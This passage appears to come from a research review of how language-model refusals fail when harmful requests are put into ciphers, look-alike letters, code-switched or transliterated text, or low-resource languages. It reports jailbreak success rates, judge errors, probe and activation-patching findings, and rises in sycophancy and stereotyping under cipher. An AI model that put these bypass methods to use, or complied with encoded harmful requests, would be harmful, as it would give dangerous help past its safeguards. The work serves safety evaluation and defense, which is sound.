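A model that can't read a request may still appear to refuse it. Mistral refused every request in bold letters, harmful or harmless, and could decode none of them. A test with only harmful requests would have given it a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues instead treated its harm gap as undefined.

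The researchers checked comprehension by asking each model to decode and restate the request. At first they required an exact match, so one wrong word counted as a failure. A looser rule moved 328 results from "could not decode" to "decoded". They had also checked only harmful requests. If a model read harmless requests less well, it might refuse them for that reason, and the harm gap would partly measure reading ability. When they checked both kinds, comprehension differed by no more than 2 percentage points in 15 of 16 combinations of model and encoding. The exception was Tülu with look-alike letters, which decoded 88 percent of harmful requests and 78 percent of harmless ones. That difference is too small to explain its results.

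Some researchers use a separate category for replies to requests the model failed to read. The judge in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) can label a reply harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or "confused". *SpeechJBB* (2026), which tests models on spoken requests, has a category for off-topic replies but counts an empty reply as a refusal. It compared its automated judge with two human annotators and found 54 disagreements in 360 comparisons. Only 2 were between a refusal and a harmful answer. The other 52 all involved the off-topic category, which suggests that replies that are neither refusals nor answers are the hardest to classify.

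Copied text causes a similar error. Models often respond to an encoded request by repeating it, and Zhang and colleagues instructed their judge to count such replies, along with irrelevant ones, as refusals. When they gave the judge 1,500 pieces of encoded text with no reply attached, it labeled every one a refusal. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the judge's decisions, and by their estimates about half or more of the "refusals" were copied text or irrelevant replies. The study's refusal rates are therefore better understood as how often models didn't engage with the request.

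To see whether copying had distorted the harm gap, the researchers recalculated it without the copied replies. The gap barely changed with look-alike letters, moving by only 0.002 for Llama. With two other encodings, it changed so much on three of the four models that the researchers set those results aside. The check does not remove irrelevant replies, and it discarded results with large harm gaps somewhat more often than those with small ones, which could make encodings look more damaging than they are.

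### Judges that mistake any answer for harm

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and count a useless reply as harmful. Zhang and colleagues tried a judge that gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether a harmful request had succeeded. It returned "yes" for between 61 and 70 percent of replies to harmless plaintext requests. On harmful requests, its rate of "yes" verdicts almost exactly matched the share of requests that the model had not refused. The researchers therefore did not report harmful-response rates.

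The choice of judge can reverse a study's conclusion. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into four languages with little training data and scored three models' replies in several ways. A search for stock refusal phrases counted every reply without one as a successful jailbreak, which gave a success rate of 96.0 percent. A language model that graded how specific and convincing the replies were gave a rate of only 2.7 percent. The researchers then read 50 replies from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English. Such replies are neither harmful answers nor refusals, but a phrase search counts them as harmful answers and Zhang's judge would count them as refusals. Nguyen and colleagues had not checked their grader against human labels, so the true rate may not be 2.7 percent,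 but 96.0 percent is clearly far too high.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed the grading scheme that Nguyen's group adapted. It scores a reply as follows:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while "specific" and "convincing" each run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that engages with the request but contains nothing useful. On a scale from 0 to 1, a phrase search rated replies an average of 0.484 higher than human graders did, while this scheme rated them 0.012 higher.

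Judges that break the decision into parts also did better in a newer comparison. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six automated judges on the same human-labeled replies. The most accurate judge splits a request into smaller questions and checks the reply against each. It agreed with people on 92.3 percent of the replies in one collection, followed by StrongREJECT at 89.5 percent. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single verdict, did worse. In a collection without outright refusals, people agreed with only 64.7 percent of its findings of harm. Both collections are in English, so these figures do not show how well the judges would handle answers in cipher or in other languages.

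### How far the results extend

Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2024 that are far less capable than today's leading systems, which may read these encodings more easily and respond to them differently. Only one encoding allowed a comparison of all four models, because the second gave usable results for only three. With 100 requests of each kind, the study cannot reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.15. The researchers set their thresholds and chose their encodings using the same 200 requests they report results on, so the findings need confirmation on new requests. They do not explain why refusal stops following harm, and they withdrew a probe result that had seemed relevant to this question.

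Despite these limits, the test still needs harmless requests, because a model of any size can score 100 percent on encoded harmful requests by refusing everything in that encoding. Only a test with both kinds of request can show whether a current model does this.

### What a sound test should report

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of safety across languages, combines these controls. It labels refusal and harmful help separately and treats unreadable verdicts as missing data. It tests comprehension and includes harmless requests. Its two main judges come from companies whose models are not under test.

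For each model and each form of request, a test should report at least:

- **Refusal rates.** The rates on harmful requests and on matched harmless ones, in plaintext and in the new form, with the harm gap for each.
- **The effect of any template.** The same rates with the template around ordinary text.
- **Comprehension.** The share of harmful and of harmless requests that the model could read, with unread requests counted separately from refusals.
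- **Kinds of reply.** Separate counts of refusals, useful answers, and copied or irrelevant text, from a judge that people have checked on replies in that form.
- **Uncertainty.** The number of requests, a margin of error for each gap, and how much the results change when the researchers repeat the test.

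## Ciphers and invented encodings

An invented encoding is a good test of whether a harm judgment holds when a request changes form, because safety training is very unlikely to have covered it. Zhang and colleagues recount that researchers found in 2023 that conversations in cipher could get past the safety training of the strongest models of the time. A high rate of harmful responses in a cipher does not show what else the model can do in it. Li and colleagues measured both the harmful responses and the model's other abilities in cipher, to see whether caution transfers along with ability when a model learns a new encoding.

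The researchers' main encoding replaces each letter with another according to a fixed table and leaves digits alone. A model cannot know the table in advance, so the researchers trained five models on encoded examples and taught three others through encoded examples in the prompt, which left those three unchanged. In the main tests, a tenth of the examples were harmful requests with harmful answers, and the rest were ordinary tasks.

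Each model then received the same questions in plaintext and in cipher. Three sets of 100 questions measured ability: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and GSM8K (math word problems). A fourth set contained 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. Two language models graded the decoded answers to these requests, and an answer counted as harmful only if both rated it at least 3 out of 5. A person checked 100 of GPT-4.1 mini's answers in cipher and found that 96 of the automated verdicts were right.

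### Ability transferred better than caution

The table gives the results for the five trained models, as percentages in plaintext and then in cipher.

| Model | General knowledge | Science | Math | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62.7 → 53.0 | 89.0 → 90.0 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 13.3 → 74.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.0 → 37.0 | 57.3 → 72.3 | 63.3 → 64.3 | 3.7 → 67.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 36.7 → 28.0 | 78.7 → 65.0 | 54.7 → 55.3 | 18.7 → 69.7 |
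| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 → 40.0 | 75.0 → 68.3 | 75.0 → 4.7 | 3.7 → 67.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.3 → 29.0 | 75.0 → 68.7 | 52.7 → 54.0 | 80.3 → 78.0 |

GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, shows the pattern most clearly. In cipher, it did about 10 points worse on general knowledge and slightly better on science and math, but its harmful-response rate rose by 61 points. Before the training, it could not read the cipher and scored zero on both ability and harm. Once it could read the cipher, it answered harmful requests as well as ordinary ones.

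The harmful-response rate also rose by 51 to 64 points for Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Mistral is an exception only because it already answered four out of five harmful plaintext requests, so its rate had little room to rise.

The models lost some ability. Qwen could solve almost no math problems in cipher, and Gemma's science score fell by nearly 14 points. The training also worsened results in plaintext. Before training, GPT-4.1 mini scored 79.3 percent on general knowledge and had a harmful-response rate of zero. The table compares each trained model with itself, so a comparison with the original model would show a larger loss of ability.

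The models that learned from examples in the prompt did better on safety. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful responses 2.3 percent of the time in plaintext and 43.0 percent in cipher, while its general knowledge score changed by 7.3 points and its other scores by 2 points or less. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet went from 0 to 12.0 percent. It kept most of its ability in science and math but lost more in general knowledge. Li and colleagues attribute much of that loss to the model often withholding a final choice or asking for clarification.

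Exam questions and harmful requests are different tasks, which makes their scores hard to compare, so the researchers rewrote the 100 harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure and a similar length. One asks for an article on protecting endangered species instead of trafficking them. Subtracting the harmful-response rate from the share of harmless requests a model answered properly gives a figure much like the harm gap, but based on answers instead of refusals.

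| Model | Harmless requests answered, plaintext | Harmless requests answered, cipher | Difference from harmful, plaintext | Difference from harmful, cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.0% | 98.3% | 85.7 points | 24.0 points |
| Llama3-8B | 91.7% | 87.3% | 88.0 points | 19.6 points |
| Gemma-7B | 89.3% | 85.0% | 70.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3% | 83.7% | 81.6 points | 16.7 points |

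The models handled harmless requests almost as well in cipher as in plaintext, even Qwen, which had failed at math. But they were much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhang's group found a similar loss with look-alike letters, but its models refused too many harmless requests, while Li's answered too many harmful ones. One likely cause of the difference is that Li's group had taught its models to answer in the encoding.

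The result held for more than one encoding and model size. Llama3-8B's harmful-response rate rose from 4.7 to 73.3 percent with an encoding that replaces letters in pairs, and from 11.0 to 66.7 percent with codes of varying length. The rate for the much larger Llama3-70B rose from 2 to 63 percent, while its ability scores changed by no more than 3 points. In three-turn conversations, Llama3-8B's rate rose only from 13.3 to 18.7 percent.

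### Whether the examples taught the models to comply

A tenth of the training examples paired a harmful request with a harmful answer, which could itself have taught the models to comply. Li and colleagues therefore trained Llama3-8B again with harmless examples only. It gave harmful answers to 1.7 percent of harmful requests in plaintext and 40.3 percent in cipher. When 20 percent of the examples were harmful, those rates rose to 5.3 percent and 79.7 percent. Harmful examples made the problem worse, but more than half of the rise seen in the main test occurred without them.

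Harmful examples had mixed effects on the models that learned from the prompt. Gemini's rate in cipher was 43.0 percent with harmful examples and 11 percent with only harmless ones, so most of its headline figure depended on the harmful examples. Claude's rate was 12.0 percent with harmful examples and 28 percent with only harmless ones. Perhaps the harmful examples made the encoded exchange look suspicious and so prompted more refusals, but the experiment did not test this.

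The low rate in plaintext also counts against the idea that training had weakened the model's caution in general. The researchers then tested whether the model just needed practice refusing by adding examples of refusals to Llama's training, once in plaintext and once in cipher. The plaintext refusals barely helped, lowering the harmful-response rate in cipher from 40.3 to 38.3 percent. The same refusals in cipher lowered it to 8.3 percent, with little change in ability.

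That is encouraging for encodings developers know about, but users can invent new ones. In *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, Long, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested language games, which alter words by simple rules, and found that safety training on one form does not carry over even to slight variations of it.

Another problem was that the trained models restated ability questions in plain English before answering in cipher, but handled harmful requests entirely in cipher. When Li's group removed the restatement entirely, Llama's harmful-response rate in cipher hardly changed, at 41.3 percent. When the model had to restate harmful requests too, the rate fell to 14.3 percent. For Gemma, also trained only on harmless examples, restating reduced the rate from 49.3 to 20.7 percent.

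The different formats did not create the gap between the model's ability and its caution. In the test, the model could still refuse many of these requests after writing them out in English, which suggests that its learned refusal was intact but the encoded text did not trigger it.

### How much a model has to understand

If harmful answers require comprehension, making the cipher harder to read should reduce both the model's ability and harm. Li and colleagues tested this by randomly deleting, replacing or inserting characters in the encoded text given to Llama3-8B. The ability figures below are averages over the three tests.

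| Noise level | Deletion: ability | Deletion: harmful | Replacement: ability | Replacement: harmful | Insertion: ability | Insertion: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49.9% | 64.3% | 49.7% | 64.0% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| 20% | 8.7% | 18.0% | 9.0% | 29.7% | 4.9% | 60.7% |
| 40% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 36.0% |

Deletions and replacements reduced both the model's ability and its rate of harmful answers, but ability fell sooner. At 15 percent deletion, the average ability score had fallen to about 21 percent, but the model still gave harmful answers to 52 percent of harmful requests.

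With insertions, however, the model still gave harmful answers to more than a third of harmful requests at the highest noise level, even though it got almost no ability questions right. Insertion keeps all the original characters in order, so the gist of a sentence is easier to recover than when characters are missing.

To check that the harmful answers were real, people read the model's replies at 30 percent insertion. They judged 44 percent of replies to harmful requests at least partly relevant, close to the automated rate of 45 percent. They judged 40 percent of replies to the matched harmless requests at least partly relevant too, so the model evidently understood more than its scores of 1 percent or less on every ability test suggested.

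The scoring explains part of this. An exam answer counted as wrong unless the model had first recovered the question, so scores could fall far below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Exam questions also depend on exact details, while a model can respond to an open-ended request after grasping only its topic and purpose. A near-zero exam score in an encoding is therefore poor evidence that the model is safe in that encoding. Developers also need to check whether the model can answer simple open-ended requests in it.

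### Flattery and stereotypes

Besides refusal, developers try to instill resistance to sycophancy, which is agreeing with users to please them, after pretraining. Li and colleagues tested this resistance by having a user state an opinion that conflicts with the benchmark's reference answer and counting how often the model sided with the user. Gemini sided with the user in 52.0 percent of cases in plaintext and 68.7 percent in cipher. For the trained GPT-4.1 mini, the figure rose from 56.0 to 70.3 percent.

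A test of bias used questions that could not be answered from the given facts, such as whether a janitor or a professor had done better in high school, so the right answer was that nobody can tell. The share of answers that followed the stereotype rose from 2.0 to 15.7 percent for Gemini and from 7.3 to 28.7 percent for GPT-4.1 mini.

These results suggest that the problem extends beyond refusals, but they are harder to interpret. A model has to read carefully to notice that a passage lacks the facts to answer a question, so one that reads slightly less well in cipher may fall back on a stereotype for that reason alone. Both models had also learned the cipher partly from harmful examples, which may have affected more than their refusals.

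### Does the model recognize the harm?

A model that answers a harmful request in cipher may have failed to represent it as harmful, or it may have represented the harm and answered anyway. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers need more or better safety data in the first case, and in the second need to repair the way the model uses its representation.

Frank's *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) argues that models detect a concept and choose a response through separate systems, linked by a connection learned in training. In four models, simple probes could identify politically sensitive topics with 94 to 99 percent accuracy. Yet Frank's *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports that one of those models answered with propaganda 94 percent of the time, while another answered accurately 88 percent of the time.

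Li and colleagues trained probes on the internal activations of Llama3-8B, after it had learned a cipher, to separate harmful from harmless requests in plaintext. They then applied the same probes to encoded versions of other requests. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 50 percent. In the middle layers (16 to 20 of 32), the probes scored about 99 percent on plaintext and 80 percent on encoded text. In the first eight layers, they scored about 50 percent on encoded text.

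This is evidence that some information about harm survives the encoding and is present partway through the model's processing, whether or not the model uses it. The 80 percent may understate how much survives, because a probe trained on plaintext can miss information that the model stores differently for encoded text.

To test cause and effect, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. While Llama processed an encoded harmful request, they replaced some of its early and middle activations with those from the same request in plaintext. The harmful-response rate fell from 52 to 2 percent in the version trained only on harmless examples, and from 68 to 8 percent in the version whose training included harmful ones.

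Llama can therefore still refuse an encoded request when it gets the internal signals that plaintext normally produces. The experiment does not prove that the missing signal was a sense of harm, because the copied activations also carry the topic, the familiar English words and everything else the model computes from the plaintext. Copying activations from harmless plaintext requests, as a comparison, would help separate these possibilities.

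### The probe result that Zhang's group withdrew

Zhang and colleagues had tried a similar probe and at first got a much stronger result. Their probe, trained on plaintext requests, separated encoded harmful requests from encoded harmless ones almost perfectly in all four of their models. This seemed to show that the models recognized harm through the encoding but didn't use that information.

The test was flawed because the researchers used encoded versions of the same requests the probe had been trained on. When a model can decode a request, its activations for the encoded version lie close to those for the plaintext. The probe could therefore succeed by matching each encoded request to its plaintext from training and repeating the label, without detecting harm.

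When the researchers tested the probe on requests that were not in its training set, its AUC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, depending on the model. With training sets of equal size, AUC was 0.19 to 0.38 higher when the training set included the test requests. The researchers withdrew the result.

The usual checks had missed this error. One check used the probe's performance on encodings that the models could not read as a baseline, since any apparent success there must be spurious. But a model that cannot read an encoding also cannot link the encoded request to its plaintext, so the error hardly appears in that baseline. It is largest in the encodings that the models read well, which are the ones of interest.

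The corrected scores support only a weak conclusion. They are lower than each model's score on new plaintext requests, so the encoding may degrade the representation of harm, though Zhang's group does not claim this. The lowest score is not evidence of a harm signal, because the harmful requests in the test were longer on average (86 characters against 74) and a classifier that used only length scored 0.654.

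Li's group avoided the flaw by training its probes on a separate set of requests, so its 80 percent score is more trustworthy than the near-perfect score that Zhang's group withdrew. Without the flaw, the two groups' results are fairly consistent. Both suggest that models represent harm less distinctly in encoded text than in plaintext, although the groups tested small models and used different encodings. Only Li's group also provides causal evidence, and it does so for just one model.

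### Recognition that comes late

Results from another probe show that the harm signal depends closely on whether the model understands the text. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) built a probe to monitor conversations about dangerous subjects such as chemical weapons. It scored about 60 percent on five ciphers that Llama-3.1-8B could not read. After the researchers trained the model to use the ciphers, the same probe, without retraining, scored up to 98.85 percent, close to its 99.90 percent on plaintext.

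This is far better than the 80 percent that Li's group found, possibly because the probes had different inputs. The probe from He and colleagues uses activations from all layers over a whole exchange, including the model's answer, while Li's probes had only the request. Once a model is writing a harmful answer, its activations have to reflect what the answer says. A model could therefore give little sign of recognizing harm when it reads a request and a clear sign once it responds. That later sign would be useful to a monitor but would come too late for the model itself to refuse.

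Frank found a similar delay as a model processes a single request. His *How Alignment Routes* traces refusal in three small models to a "gate", a component in an intermediate layer that detects signs of sensitive content and starts the process of refusal. Later components strengthen the signal. When he encoded requests in a substitution cipher, which he taught the models through examples in the prompt, the measured signal fell by 66 percent in Qwen3-8B, 70 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 88 percent in Phi-4-mini. The models mostly treated the encoded requests as puzzles to decode.

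In Phi-4-mini, the signal at the gate was similar for encoded sensitive requests and harmless ones. For the encoded requests, it rose above the harmless level only in layers after the gate. When Frank copied the gate's activation from the plaintext version into the encoded run, an automated check found refusals in 58 of 120 cases, compared with none before. The same intervention produced no refusals in Qwen3-8B, but that model had refused only 9 of the 120 requests in plaintext, so the test had little chance of showing an effect.

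Frank cautions that the later signal could come from processing a cipher rather than from understanding the request. Still, his results agree with Li's on timing. Li's group found that Llama needed the first eight layers to read its cipher. When the researchers switched off what those layers had learned in training, successful decoding fell from 85.3 to 2.3 percent. A model that uses its early layers for decoding has fewer left to recognize harm and act on it.

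The evidence therefore best supports a mixture of the two explanations. In the small models that researchers have examined, information about harm does form for encoded requests, but it is weaker and forms later than for plaintext, and it often fails to trigger a refusal. This would also explain why restating the request in English helps. The model then has familiar text to work from before it starts its answer, so its early layers no longer have to decode anything.

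### Newer models

All of the models in these experiments are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026. Li's group tested commercial models by prompting them in April 2026, and the newest one it scored, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant, behaved very differently from Gemini. It gave harmful answers in cipher to only 1 percent of harmful requests, and refused 70 percent in plain English and another 26 percent in cipher. Li and colleagues suggest that a filter or fallback policy made the model reject the encoded exchange as a whole.

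Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned an empty refusal to the encoded prompts. The researchers attributed this to new filtering by the provider and left both models out of their results. Such a filter also blocks harmless requests, so these refusals are not evidence of how the models judge harm.

Rivasseau (2026) reports in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* that communicating in a learned cipher also weakens the safeguards of newer frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

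## Foreign languages

Unlike a cipher, a language has native speakers, many of whom could not switch to English if a safeguard failed. Models are trained on far more text in some languages than in others, and translation can change what a request means. When a harm judgment fails in a language, people who want to misuse the model can use that language to get around its training, and everyone else who speaks the language is less protected than English speakers.

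In 2023, researchers found that translating harmful requests into languages with little training data could get GPT-4 to answer them. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) cites another early study, which found that models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in such languages as in widely used ones.

### Refusals fall as training data thins out

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, sent translated requests in 23 languages to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9 percent in medium-resource languages and 43.9 percent in low-resource languages. The paper calls a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1 percent of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and low-resource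 if it makes up less than 0.1 percent. Companies rarely publish how much text in each language their models were trained on, so researchers estimate it from Common Crawl.

The researchers also measured the refusal rate for harmless requests, which averaged 9.8 percent in the low-resource languages. Each cell below gives the share of harmful requests refused, the share of harmless requests refused, and the harm gap.

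| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.9% / 9.0% / 0.14 | 86.2% / 1.0% / 0.85 | 38.6% / 0.8% / 0.38 |
| Amharic | 4.4% / 5.4% / −0.01 | 72.7% / 14.4% / 0.58 | 9.8% / 7.0% / 0.03 |
| Burmese | 29.5% / 8.4% / 0.21 | 54.9% / 3.8% / 0.51 | 40.2% / 8.0% / 0.32 |
| Khmer | 31.1% / 7.0% / 0.24 | 74.3% / 5.4% / 0.69 | 44.8% / 5.2% / 0.40 |
| Sinhala | 41.4% / 11.6% / 0.30 | 67.0% / 5.8% / 0.61 | 40.9% / 4.8% / 0.36 |
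| Yoruba | 43.5% / 39.8% / 0.04 | 66.6% / 30.4% / 0.36 | 20.8% / 9.8% / 0.11 |

Qwen refused more harmful requests in Yoruba than in the other five languages. But it refused harmless Yoruba requests almost as often as harmful ones, so Yoruba speakers get little protection and many unnecessary refusals.

The amount of training data in a language does not fully determine how well a model judges harm in it. In Swahili, Gemma distinguished harmful from harmless requests about as well as some models of similar size do in English, while Qwen could barely distinguish them. *LinguaSafe* (2025), another multilingual benchmark, found that results vary significantly even among languages with similar resources.

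### Translated, mixed and respelled requests

*Minionese* compares four ways of changing a request's language. Ifebi and colleagues started with 385 harmful requests, wrote a harmless counterpart for each, and produced versions in 18 languages. They sorted the languages into four tiers, from well-resourced ones such as English and Chinese (tier 1) to Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní (tier 4). A question about boiling an egg illustrates the four ways of changing the language, using Russian.

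| Form | Example | What the weakness mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Как сварить яйцо? | How much training data the language has |
| Code-switching (mixing two languages) | How do I сварить яйцо? | The mixing itself; training data matters less |
| Transliteration (writing the language in another script) | Kak svarit yaytso? | The language's usual script |
| Translationese (wording typical of machine translation) | Каким образом можно сварить яйцо? | Training data, and the altered wording |

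The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. They counted a reply as a failure if WildGuard, an open guard model, did not label it a refusal. With plain translation, Llama's failure rate rose from about 8 percent in tier 1 to nearly 80 percent in tier 4, where Qwen failed about 55 percent of the time and Aya about 35 percent. Llama's refusals dropped suddenly between tiers 2 and 3. It mostly refused in 75 percent of the combinations of language and form in tier 2, but in only 31 percent of those in tier 3.

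Translationese raised failure rates in some middle-tier languages. Aya's rate in Korean rose from 14 to 51 percent, and Llama's in Hindi from 15 to 48 percent. Ifebi and colleagues suspect that the new phrasing makes harm harder to detect. Their method also machine-translated each request three times, so some requests may have lost their harmful meaning.

The effect of transliteration depended on the script. Llama failed on 99 percent of harmful Hindi requests written in Latin letters, which many Hindi speakers use for everyday typing. For French, which already uses Latin letters, the researchers mixed in Cyrillic letters, and the failure rate was zero.

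However, script does not fully explain the results. Qwen's failure rate in Yoruba fell from 75 percent in translation to zero in transliteration, even though Yoruba already uses Latin letters, with added accents and dots, and romanizing it should change little. Qwen also answered romanized Russian less often than English, although Russian is normally written in Cyrillic.

Code-switching worked more evenly across the tiers. Ifebi and colleagues propose that it disrupts how a model identifies a text's language. But most of their activation measurements used fully translated requests, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

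### Commercial models

Larger commercial models do much better. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The table gives harmful-response rates for the requests in their ordinary form.

| Language | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
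|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0% | 6.0% | 11.5% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Spanish | 4.0% | 4.0% | 16.0% | 5.0% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
| German | 3.0% | 2.5% | 17.0% | 4.5% | 13.5% | 14.0% |
| Chinese | 5.5% | 4.0% | 12.0% | 3.5% | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Arabic | 5.5% | 2.0% | 15.5% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 13.5% |
| Turkish | 6.0% | 5.0% | 26.5% | 12.5% | 46.5% | 28.0% |
| Korean | 5.0% | 2.0% | 20.0% | 6.5% | 42.5% | 24.0% |
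| Bengali | 8.0% | 1.5% | 44.5% | 15.5% | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Swahili | 5.5% | 6.0% | 17.0% | 39.5% | 45.0% | 33.0% |
| Telugu | 4.0% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 35.5% | 50.0% | 49.5% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful answers no more than 8 percent of the time in any language, so a large gap between languages is avoidable. Making a model larger is not enough to close the gap, because Llama gave harmful answers in Telugu about half the time with both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Sonnet's rate in English was 6 percent, as high as in any other language, although that is only 12 answers. When the researchers rewrote the requests to get past safeguards, the safety ranking of the languages changed, and no language was safest in every case.

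Atil and colleagues also tried two defenses. In one, they prompted the model to check its own answer for harm. This removed at least 90 percent of GPT-4o's harmful answers in every language. But Llama-3.1-70B's rate of harmful answers in Bengali fell only from 38.0 to about 29.5 percent, and Qwen2.5-7B's rate in English more than doubled, from 11.5 to 27.5 percent. A weaker model may not follow the extra instructions well enough to benefit from them.

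The other defense was a small classifier trained to recognize unsafe answers from Qwen2.5-7B. On answers from the other five models, its best version caught 89 percent of the unsafe ones, but 45 percent of the answers it flagged were safe. The researchers used only harmful requests, so they did not measure how often either defense would block answers to harmless ones.

Newer models have low failure rates in the languages their developers report. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 covers Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt, 3.7 percent of answers to harmful requests facilitated the harm, and the model refused 0.09 percent of harmless requests. On the consumer site, the rates were 1.5 and 0.47 percent.

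These figures pool all seven languages, so a much higher rate in one could go unnoticed. If each language supplied the same number of requests and six had a harmful-response rate of 2 percent, the seventh would need a rate of nearly 14 percent to produce the overall 3.7 percent. None of the seven is low-resource by Aziz's definition, so the figures provide no evidence about how Opus 5 handles Yoruba or Khmer.

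### Tests by national institutes

Public institutes have begun to test models in more languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili (Swahili), Malay and Telugu. Human annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant.

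One model averaged 85.1 percent acceptable answers and the other 73.7 percent, but the report does not say which is which. Every language came within about 10 to 15 percent of English. Results were weakest on prompts designed to override a model's instructions, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Some prompts were harmful and others harmless, so the overall scores do not separate harmful help from over-refusal.

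The Canadian team found that a translated test can stop measuring what its designers intended. The team judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a helpful answer was no longer a failure. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise argues that a multilingual test must fit the culture and institutions in which people use a model.

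### Translation errors and unreliable judges

Some apparent safety failures in low-resource languages may be errors in the tests. If machine translation garbles a harmful request into a harmless one, answering it is not a safety failure. The model may also misread a good translation and reply with something useless, or the judge may misread the reply.

A model's measured failure rate depends on what a study counts as a failure. Ifebi and colleagues recorded a 96 percent failure rate for Qwen2.5-7B on Swahili requests from AdvBench, while Atil and colleagues, using the same model and collection, found harmful answers to only 36 percent. Ifebi's group counted every coherent reply that was not a refusal, while Atil's counted only unsafe answers and labeled invalid ones separately. Many of Qwen's Swahili replies were therefore probably neither refusals nor harmful help.

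The choice of judge seems to matter almost as much. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the set of translated requests that Aziz's group later extended. It reported that Gemma-2-9B complied with 56.6 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba, while Aziz's group found that the same model failed to refuse 33.4 percent. Wang's group translated the replies into English and used WildGuard to judge them, whereas Aziz's group used GPT-4o-mini, which tended to label too many replies as refusals.

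Grading replies only as "safe" or "unsafe" hides the same problem. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* reports that under such grading a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global, would score 96 percent for safety on harmful requests in mixed languages, although it refused only 66 percent of them and about 30 percent of its replies were confused.

Judges can also miss real harm. In the joint exercise, the automated judge disagreed with people on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. The most common reason was that the judge accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. Refusals can also be hard to spot, since the models avoided refusing directly in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a flat no would seem impolite.

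These errors make the rates in low-resource languages uncertain, sometimes by 20 points or more, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even the lower figure for Gemma in Yoruba is about six times its 5.5 percent rate in high-resource languages, by the same judge's ratings. Atil's group also had native speakers check 100 answers in every language except Swahili. Agreement was lower in Bengali (0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect) than in English (0.86), but still high enough to support the large differences among the open models.

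### Whether one refusal direction works in every language

Wang and colleagues examined whether models have a separate refusal mechanism for each language. They computed a refusal direction from English requests and removed it from a model's activations as it answered requests in 14 languages. The model complied with harmful requests much more often in all of them. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect, and the directions for different languages were roughly parallel. The researchers concluded that one refusal direction is universal across "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests.

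A shared direction does not guarantee equal protection. Wang and colleagues argue that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, which weakens the refusal signal. They measured this with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are well separated and near 0 when they overlap. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. Yet it complied with 82.9 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5 percent in German, so separation by this measure cannot explain the difference in compliance on its own.

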